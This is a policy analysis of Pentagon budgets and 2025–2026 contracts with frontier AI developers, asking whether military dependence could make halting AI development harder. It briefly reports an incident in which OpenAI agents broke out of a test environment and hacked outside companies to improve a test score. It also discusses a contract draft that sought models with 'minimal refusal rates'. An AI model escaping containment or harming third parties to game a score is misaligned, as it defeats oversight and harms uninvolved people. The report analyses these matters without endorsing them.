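# Defense contracts with frontier AI developers as a sign that halting AI is becoming harder

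## What could defense contracts tell us about whether AI can still be halted?

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) became a customer of frontier AI developers in 2025. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to four of them, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the last of which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were meant to speed up the adoption of advanced AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

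Those contracts may help show whether a government could still stop the development of more powerful AI if it decided that it should. A military that relied heavily on AI would argue strongly against cutting off the supply, and if the Pentagon is becoming that reliant, budgets and contracts would be among the first public signs. But the contracts could also mean much less, because armed forces buy many things that they later drop, and a government can depend on today's models without needing next year's.

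### Why some people want the option of a halt

Calls for a halt rest mostly on the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually every task of economic value. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), such calls stem from the fear that people would lose control of such a system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction, while other industries must guard against risks hundreds of times less likely.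 All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that openly favors a halt. The institute produces much of the detailed writing on the subject, which is likely to stress the dangers of delaying one.

In July 2026, people inside the companies voiced the worry themselves. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A week later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of those companies. In the full text, which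 the newsletter thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but not yet to slow it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

These people want to keep the option of halting AI, but that option could be lost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from the Berkeley institute, lists fifteen developments that could remove it. Ten concern chips, training methods and dangerous models. For example, AI chips may spread too widely for anyone to track, or researchers may learn to train equally capable models with far less computing (estimates of that gain run from threefold to sixtyfold a year). The other five are political. One of them is growing dependence on AI in the economy, the military and daily life, which makes the immediate drawbacks of restraint more visible. Barnett rates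 this dependence "difficult" to reverse and progress in training methods "almost impossible" to reverse. So even a complete account of military dependence would cover only part of one of the fifteen developments, and Barnett does not consider that development among the hardest to reverse.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, makes a similar argument about money: once AI can do most jobs, the temptation to keep developing it will be intense and industry lobbyists will fight any pause. Dickens also gives a good reason to doubt that pausing will only get harder with time. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts to take people's jobs, the demand for a pause may outweigh the profits.

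Pessimists think this ends in lock-in, a state in which the losses from halting AI have grown so large that a government would no longer choose to halt it, even though it could. This differs from being unable to enforce a halt, as a government would be if it lost track of the world's AI chips.

### Removing a company, withdrawing models, freezing training

The word "halt" can refer to quite different government actions, and the Pentagon might accept one of them while fighting another.

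A government can remove a single company by barring it from contracts and networks and buying from a rival. The obstacle is vendor lock-in, which means dependence on a supplier that is costly to replace even where rivals exist. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memo, already directs civilian agencies to avoid lock-in and to consider where their AI comes from and whether they can move their data elsewhere. But the memo does not apply to AI that agencies acquire as a component of a national security system, so it excludes much of the military use at issue.

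A government can also withdraw models that are already in use, from every supplier at once, so switching to a rival supplier would not help. It then matters how much staff rely on AI as a working tool, which depends on whether they can still do the work without it and how quickly they could go back to doing so.

Finally, a government can freeze the training of stronger models and leave the existing ones running. This is what people usually mean by halting AI development. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using current AI. Every model on a Pentagon network would keep working after such a freeze. Any Pentagon objection would be about better models that it does not yet have, which it may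 have planned around or may expect an adversary to build. Contracts for existing models provide little evidence about that kind of dependence.

A freeze can be hard to distinguish from a withdrawal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a halt that covers both the development and the deployment of frontier systems. Barnett's later paper explains how a freeze that comes too late could become something like a withdrawal. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but only a few chips are needed to run it afterwards, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of successors. Apart from any problem of dependence, Barnett notes that rival states would accept a freeze only if they could check on each other, and they may refuse to open military data centers to inspectors.

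### From a budget line to a refusal

The argument that contracts lead to lock-in is a series of steps, each causing the next. The government budgets money for AI and signs contracts, the military starts using the models, alternatives decline, officials come to see the supply of models as vital, and the government resists a halt. Evidence for an early step does not show that a later one will follow.

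Budgets are the easiest part to observe, but budget figures can refer to different stages of the process. The administration first sends Congress a request. Congress authorizes programs, chiefly in the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy but provides no money. The money comes from appropriations, which the Constitution requires before any funds can leave the Treasury, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The Pentagon can then obligate the funds, which means legally committing to pay, typically by signing a contract. Spending, the actual payment, comes last. The administration can also make a mandatory request, which asks Congress for funds through a special budget bill (reconciliation) outside the yearly defense appropriations. One such law, of July 2025, provided $156.2 billion for defense, which the Pentagon may obligate through fiscal year 2029,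 according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Such money can raise a single year's total even though officials will commit it over several years and Congress may never provide it again. This link in the chain holds only if a budget line pays for frontier models in particular and Congress funds it.

Each of the July 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government can pay under a contract, and it is easily mistaken for the amount obligated or spent, which can be far lower. For example, the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back after technical problems. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion, some 6% of the original ceiling, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

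The form of a contract also matters. The Pentagon buys a good deal of new technology through prototype agreements, flexible contracts that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and are used to develop and test a product before deciding whether to buy it in quantity. Trials of commercial technology for defense purposes qualify, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the company completes it successfully, production can follow without a new competition. Congress allowed this in the authorization act for fiscal year 2015, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). A modest trial could therefore become a standing arrangement before any rival gets a second chance, though in practice it often does not. Of 18 weapons programs GAO examined that had used prototype agreements,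 two planned to move to production this way, while ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts. Obligations that keep growing, renewals, and a move from testing to production would be evidence of a deepening commitment.

CDAO's 2025 announcement names the commands and data platforms through which staff can reach commercial models. This shows that staff have access, but not whether they use the models in military work or rely on them. To find out, one would need to know which tasks people do with the models, how often, and what happens to those tasks when the models are unavailable.

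The Pentagon could lose its alternatives to an AI model in more than one way. If it lost access to one company's models, it could switch to a rival's. Its 2026 break with Anthropic, after a dispute over military uses of the company's models, tests little beyond its ability to make that switch. If the government withdrew all models, the Pentagon would have to fall back on people and older software, so the evidence to look for would be units that had stopped training analysts to do the work by hand or had retired the systems that AI replaced. A freeze on training new models would leave existing ones in use, so the relevant evidence would be staffing or weapons plans that work only if models keep improving on schedule.

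The companies' own statements are close to worthless as evidence that officials regard the supply as vital, because sellers have an interest in appearing indispensable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how AI companies have increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security; OpenAI argued in a regulatory submission that state-level AI rules could undermine national security. It would mean more if officials went out of their way to protect a company as a national champion, a domestic company that a government protects or promotes because it sees the company's success as a national interest. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) lists state aid, encouragement of domestic mergers and opposition to foreign takeovers as typical means. Governments also use purchasing as industrial policy, but they can buy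 from a company without caring much whether it survives. For a prototype project above $500 million, Pentagon leaders must determine in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives and must inform Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Such a determination about a frontier model would be an official statement of its importance, though perhaps a rather formulaic one.

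When a government resists a halt, it is hard to know why. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* offers an explanation that doesn't involve existing contracts: militaries fear surprise, and governments fear strategic inferiority. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government with no AI contracts could refuse a halt for these reasons. Dependence would be a more convincing explanation if officials named operations that would fail, or if the services that use AI most objected most strongly.

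Governments may sign defense contracts because they are already convinced that AI is vital. Barnett and Scher expect governments to involve themselves more in AI development as the technology gains military and economic importance. If the conviction comes first, the contracts are still a useful sign of it, but cancelling them would not make a halt any easier to achieve.

### What a good indicator would have to do

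A measure is useful as a warning if it changes before the outcome does, outsiders can observe it, and it does not rise for unrelated reasons. Contracts do well on the first criterion because they are normally signed before deployment, which normally comes before reliance, so they could give years of notice. Such an early signal will also produce false alarms, because many contracts will never lead to deployment or reliance.

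Defense contracts are harder to observe than press releases suggest. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototype agreements led to production. For fiscal year 2023, the department reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. Outsiders have even more difficulty following what happens on classified networks.

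Arguably the most serious problem is that defense contracts with AI developers can grow for reasons unrelated to how hard AI is to halt. The Pentagon's obligations for prototype agreements and the production agreements that follow them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In 2021, when the Army's use of these agreements peaked, $3.4 billion of its obligations went to developing a COVID-19 vaccine. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made such agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition track. A jump in AI contracts of this type could therefore reflect a change in how the Pentagon buys software, or a bigger defense budget, with no change in how much anyone relies on the models.

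Barnett doubts that reliable indicators exist. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before a halt becomes unenforceable, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, so governments may discover the point of no return only after passing it. Barnett concludes that they should act early and not wait for clearer signals. But these examples concern chips and model capabilities. Military dependence differs because it grows inside organizations that keep budgets, staffing tables and fallback plans, and an auditor with the right clearance can ask them what they would do if the models became unavailable.

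## How much does the Pentagon spend on AI, and how much of it concerns frontier models?

The Pentagon does not appear to publish a figure for its spending on frontier models. It requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, mostly for drones. For fiscal 2027, it requested $58.5 billion for AI and command systems. Most of this is for data centers, and Congress has not provided that money. Excluding the data centers and the main command systems leaves between $7 billion and $10 billion of the 2027 request, and an unknown part of that is for frontier models.

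### Fiscal 2026: an AI budget made of drones

CDO Magazine (2025) reported the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request as a record investment in AI and autonomy, and as the first time these capabilities had a dedicated budget line. Breaking Defense (2025) more accurately described it as money for autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* gives a senior defense official's breakdown: $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for autonomous craft on the water, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Vehicles therefore made up about $12.0 billion, or 90% of the total. Another $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities", chiefly the software that lets these machines operate together.

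Those parts add up to about $13.2 billion. CDO Magazine also lists $200 million for "AI and automation technologies", which seems to account for the rest of the headline figure. If so, only 1.5% of that figure was for AI outside the vehicle programs and their software.

The $200 million figure undercounts the Pentagon's other AI work. According to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, the Pentagon requested $582.6 million for Alpha-1 for the same year. The program provides shared tools and prototypes to help the department adopt AI and autonomy. The official's breakdown must have either counted much of Alpha-1 as autonomy software or left it out.

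The Pentagon's dedicated autonomy funding is spread across 348 lines of its FY-26 budget request. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the money by searching the budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". A total assembled this way depends heavily on what officials choose to label as autonomy. It could also miss an office that buys access to a chatbot without using any of those terms in its paperwork.

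### Fiscal 2027: a much larger request

For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.45 trillion for defense, including $350 billion in mandatory funding. The 2026 budget also relied on $113.3 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). Congress passed the reconciliation law that provided the 2026 money in July 2025, but the 2027 mandatory request needs another such law.

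The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups four items under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". They total $102.5 billion, or 29% of the mandatory request.

| Item | Request | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, logistics, training and control software |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers, AI chips and other computing |
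| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | "Disruptive capabilities"; the details are classified |
| Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

The $53.6 billion for drones would go through a single small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the office's total request at $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. Little of the drone money is for the kind of AI that matters for a halt. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defend against enemy ones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and containers. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let machines work together, and the description of that item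 doesn't mention frontier models.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems from all sources of funding, four times the $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026. This is a fairer comparison than DefenseScoop's (2026), which uses the $53.6 billion, a figure that includes defenses against drones that the 2026 figure leaves out.

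The two smaller AI items may be closer to frontier models, but it is hard to tell. The $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence could pay for a lot of frontier AI or none. The Pace Setting Projects are more informative, because several involve the kind of office and intelligence work that commercial language models do well. Their funding would go to the Alpha-1 line, and the Pentagon says the projects should help it build up models, infrastructure, data, policies and talent.

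The Overview Book also gives the figure that most people will meet first, $58.5 billion for AI and "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control", the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. It lists four parts:

- $46.0 billion for the AI infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to build commercial and in-house AI into military and business systems
- $2.3 billion for two command systems, Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network
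- $2.2 billion for AI research and development

These add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion of the $58.5 billion total unexplained. A later chapter labels the whole total an investment "in AI", without mentioning command and control.

That chapter also describes GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, and promises them the latest models from "the top American frontier AI labs", but gives no price for it. Although the headline AI figure rose sharply, Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget contains fewer direct references to AI than earlier ones, and that requests fell for several efforts run by CDAO, the office that signed the 2025 frontier contracts. According to the article, the total probably understates federal AI investment, because many programs include AI without naming it.

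### What the $46 billion would buy

Sovereign AI Infrastructure would mostly fund computing capacity for AI. The Pentagon currently buys graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) in disconnected clusters, an approach that its mandatory overview calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The Pentagon wants to replace these clusters with a coordinated network that would include a central core for training, regional computing centers located with the military's combatant commands in the United States and abroad, and containerized computers for use in the field.

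The largest share, $29.5 billion, is for what the Pentagon calls the AI Arsenal. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the money would build hardened data centers at several sites, secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and install a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers in them. The entry omits the number of machines, the contractors and the delivery dates, which is unusual for a purchase of this size.

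The official plan for "sovereign" AI computing combines government-owned computing with sites that contractors own and operate, and the Overview Book adds commercial capacity for surges in demand. The Pentagon does not say how it would divide the money among these three. The word "sovereign" suggests that the government would own everything, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* interprets it this way, contrasting the project with the use of commercial cloud providers. A Pentagon official said the computing would support AI across the entire federal government, not just the military, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

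Officials expect to run frontier models on these machines. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, reports that the team building the arsenal has to secure enough capacity to process large amounts of data quickly "using frontier AI". But the hardware doesn't tie the Pentagon to a particular developer, because a GPU can also run a rival's model, a freely downloadable one or one that the Pentagon trains itself. The planned training core suggests that the Pentagon may want to do some training, although this could mean only adapting commercial models to military data. Owning the data centers could make officials more likely to resist a freeze on training stronger models, depending on how the military comes to use the centers.

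### Why one report gives $4.2 billion

Defence Blog puts the infrastructure request at $4.2 billion, DefenseScoop's article on the supercomputers puts it at nearly $30 billion, and the official overview puts it at $46.0 billion. Each figure is correct, but they cover different things. An attachment to the overview lists every line of the mandatory request, three of which are for Sovereign AI Infrastructure.

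| Organization and account | Request |
|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, operations | $12.3 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

Defence Blog used a table of procurement lines, where only the $4.2 billion appears under the program's own name. The $29.5 billion is also procurement money, but the Pentagon listed it under a general line called "Major Equipment, OSD". The $12.3 billion is for operations, so a procurement table would not include it. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, also cites the $4.2 billion, but correctly describes it as an amount within the procurement budget.

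The justification book for the Office of the Secretary confirms the $29.5 billion and shows that none of it would come from regular appropriations. Mandatory money in that equipment line totals $30.5 billion because it includes another $1.0 billion for a new national security investment fund. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* gives $12.4 billion for the Defense Information Systems Agency's operations, while the attachment gives $12.3 billion. The $85 million the agency would also receive to repair facilities probably explains the difference.

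### What Congress did with the request

All $46.0 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill. In June, Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported that Senate appropriators had played down the prospects of another such bill for defense. Congress went ahead with the regular budget, and by August three of the four House and Senate committees responsible had marked up the Pentagon's spending proposal, according to McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. Federal Budget IQ reports that House appropriators fully funded the Defense Information Systems Agency's regular request, but Congress had no bill to consider for the agency's much larger mandatory request. Federal Budget IQ warned that asking for a critical capability outside the normal process greatly increased the risk of getting little or nothing.

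The prospects worsened in November, when Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). If Congress passed a smaller one, he said, it would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. AI data centers would then compete with more immediate military expenses for much less money.

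The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save part of the request by moving it into regular funding. Its November bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion in regular funding, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Munitions would get the most, with $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts. The bill would also provide $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. The drone office would get an additional $3 billion, about 5% of what the administration wanted for it.

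These four items appear to account for about $59 billion of the $69 billion that the committee moved, leaving about $10 billion for everything else. Even if all of that went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a quarter of that request, and there is little reason to expect AI to get all of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists eight areas in which the committee recommends more than the administration's regular request. They include drones, shipbuilding and alliances, but not AI. The committee says the list is not exhaustive, so the bill may still contain smaller sums for AI.

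The committee objected mainly to the method of funding. It argued that one-time money weakens the stable demand that companies need before they invest, and that programs funded this way get no extension when Congress resorts to a stopgap budget. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee made a similar complaint about Golden Dome. None of these objections is to military AI itself, so senators could share them and still consistently vote to fund data centers through the regular budget.

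Congress had still not finished the regular defense spending bill in December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend stopgap funding from December 11 to March 19, 2027. It includes full-year spending bills for Congress itself and for military construction and veterans, but not for the rest of defense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text of the yearly defense authorization act with the same date, cannot provide the missing funding.

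### Taking the headline figure apart

The size of the Pentagon's 2027 "AI budget" depends on what counts as AI. A broad count would add the Overview Book's $58.5 billion for AI and command systems to its $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, for a total of $112.5 billion. The table below removes one category at a time.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI, command systems and autonomous systems together | – | $112.5 billion |
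| Remove drones and other autonomous systems | $54.0 billion | $58.5 billion |
| Remove Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | $56.2 billion |
| Remove Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Remove the other mandatory AI requests | $0 to $2.9 billion | $7.3 to $10.2 billion |

The last step gives a range because the Pentagon does not make clear whether the $58.5 billion includes AI-Enabled Deterrence and the Pace Setting Projects, together worth $2.9 billion. If it does, they must overlap with the named categories, which account for all but $1.2 billion of the total.

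The order of the steps affects how large each cut looks. Starting with everything that needs a reconciliation bill would remove the $46.0 billion for infrastructure and $39.2 billion of the money for autonomous systems. Together, these make up three-quarters of the $112.5 billion, before any argument about what counts as AI. The amount left at the end of the table was also still only a request, since the regular defense bill was unfinished.

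Some of the remaining $7.3 billion to $10.2 billion must have little to do with frontier developers. The largest part is $6.8 billion for building AI into military and business systems. This includes software the Pentagon wrote itself and uses such as sensing and maneuvering, where older, more specialized AI is common. The research money may go to almost any technique. The table may also exclude some spending on frontier models, because a command system can contain a commercial model and a contractor's data center can host one. The remainder is therefore a rough guide to where most of the model spending would be, not a strict upper limit.

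The 2025 contracts provide another rough check. If the Pentagon paid all four frontier developers up to their contract ceilings in one year, it would spend $800 million, or 1.4% of the $58.5 billion.

### What a budget line can reveal about dependence

Even an exact figure for frontier models would be a poor measure of dependence, because access to a model is cheap by military standards. In the mandatory request, 14 F-35A fighters cost about $122 million each, so the full $200 million ceiling of one frontier contract would not buy two. An intelligence unit could become unable to work without a subscription that costs less than one aircraft. The Pentagon could also spend $46 billion on data centers and still easily replace any model that runs in them. It says in the Overview Book that it will fund real-time evaluation of its AI tools so that it can "pivot from non-performant models". If that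 works, a larger AI budget might reduce its dependence on any one developer.

Budget lines are more useful for showing whether officials plan to keep paying. A program in the regular budget gets money every year unless someone acts to stop it, and its contractors and staff will defend it. The AI Arsenal is not yet such a program. The justification book projects regular funding of $190 million in 2028 for the whole equipment line that contains it, and no more than $438 million in any year through 2031. These projections leave out mandatory money, and the cost of running the data centers could appear elsewhere, but they include no yearly commitment close to the size of the initial purchase. Moving the data centers into regular appropriations in a later budget, as the Senate committee proposes for munitions, would be a stronger sign of lock-in than the $46 billion request.

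One-time money can also be meant to create lock-in. In the same mandatory request, the Pentagon wrote that $17.1 billion for Golden Dome would "create irreversible momentum" and "lock in progress". That attempt evidently fell short, since the Senate committee moved only $9.4 billion of the Golden Dome money into its bill. AI infrastructure has fared worse so far, because the committee gave priority to missiles, fighters and drones when choosing what to move. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress already sees AI supply as vital, though some senators may expect private companies to build the data centers anyway.

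## What did the 2025 contracts commit the Pentagon and the AI companies to?

CDAO's 2025 contracts committed the Pentagon to pay each of the four companies about $2 million, 1% of the $200 million headline figure. In return, the companies agreed to build prototypes, advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, run exercises with its staff and brief it on future models. The payments are too small to make either side depend on the other. The joint work is more likely to create that dependence, particularly where a company adapts a model for military use and keeps control of it.

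### A $200 million ceiling with $2 million committed

CDAO signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. All four awards are prototype agreements with the same purpose in the Pentagon's notices, to develop frontier AI prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Enterprise work is military administration, such as personnel and purchasing. OpenAI (2025) emphasized that side in its announcement, where it called the work a pilot program and gave as examples health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defense.

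CDAO obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, according to the contract database HigherGov. The July awards started with the same amount, as HigherGov shows for Anthropic. HigherGov lists one of the July awards under AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. xAI presumably signed through this company, since the award's month, value and terms match those of the award CDAO announced for xAI. The Pentagon therefore committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million across all four companies.

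At first the OpenAI contract looked more generous than that. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which have huge advertised totals spread over many years, with only a small part guaranteed. OpenAI's work was due to finish by July 2026, so the $200 million seemed likely to arrive quickly. It evidently did not, since by March 31, 2026, the end date had moved to June 2027 and the total obligated had risen by only one dollar, presumably through a bookkeeping change.

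The other $198 million per company is optional. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the four awards reach $800 million only if CDAO exercises all its options, which are rights to buy more under the same contract. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead described the awards as contracts under which the Pentagon orders services as it needs them. A defense official declined to say whether the Pentagon had ordered any. Under either description, the Pentagon can wind down the arrangement by ordering nothing more.

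The agreements could still lead to much larger production contracts. HigherGov lists the awards as competed, so a successful prototype could move into production without another competition. But all four companies have this advantage, so it protects them more from newcomers than from each other. Each award's ceiling is also below the $500 million threshold that triggers a written finding of national security importance, so CDAO could sign all four without anyone formally stating how much the military needs frontier AI.

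Larger follow-on awards are hard for outsiders to spot. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists $3.5 million obligated under it, 75% more than OpenAI had received from the better known CDAO contract. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, almost nobody noticed the agreement for about five months. Poulson blames the disclosure rules, which exempt agreements of this type from USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website. The government has also begun to require a login for the other database that used to list them.

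In 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. OpenAI did so through a February 27 amendment to its 2025 contract. A month later, the public record of that contract showed only the extra dollar. Either the expansion cost the Pentagon very little or the Pentagon paid for it another way, such as through a cloud provider's contract or a classified order.

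### What the two sides agreed to exchange

Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of contract records. The news outlet The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained them in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that go well beyond a sale of software.

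All four contracts set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies provide access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and report on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

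Much of this resembles ordinary consulting, and the contracts don't show how much of the agreed work the parties have done. But Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the labs are far more closely integrated into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. The contract language supports her on one point. It describes the goal as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the military's needs are meant to influence the models themselves.

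The terms about future models matter most for a halt. Under the contracts, Pentagon briefings can inform what the companies develop and release, and the companies share projections of future models. OpenAI publicly offers government customers similar insight so that they "can plan ahead". A freeze on training would disrupt any military plan that relied on such projections. But armed forces receive forecasts about many technologies without relying heavily on them. Showing that the Pentagon depends on these projections would require its adoption plans, which it may share with the companies but has not released with the contracts.

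The companies also agreed to forecast risks. According to the contracts, frontier developers can help the Pentagon understand the dangers of upcoming models and "avoid strategic surprise". This could make a halt easier, because officials would hear early about a model that was too dangerous to build. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that the forecasts deserve much trust. She told The Intercept that they have come with little evidence and have stressed risks that benefit the companies, including a supposed AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Fear of a race is a reason to keep building AI, but fear of extinction is a reason to stop. Her objection about conflicts of interest is still strong, because a company that hopes to sell the Pentagon its next model is a poor judge of whether anyone should build it.

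Later versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, which the government redacted. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, these engineers have security clearances, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight." The records released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

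In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon also added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need another modification before they could use OpenAI's services under the contract. That requirement is not much of an obstacle, since the two sides agreed on the earlier modifications quickly. OpenAI had introduced the contract as a pilot for mostly administrative work, and about eight months later it covered classified networks and engineers at military headquarters. The obligated sum barely changed, so tracking spending alone would not have revealed this expansion.

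### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial AI models decline some requests for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military user may want a model that does such work, and one of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for one.

The document, labeled P00003, is an updated version of the 2025 contract. It includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document does not explain which requests the models were supposed to accept, so The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* does not report them. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means a model with few or no safeguards.

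An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also said the document was a draft.

There are reasons to doubt this account, though none is conclusive. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received carries a draft label. A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later and said after several days that the document was not the final version. The lawyer said the correct one would follow but gave no definite date. The Pentagon's denial covers only "any active" contract with OpenAI,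 so it does not rule out an earlier version that has since lapsed. The February 27 version keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it.

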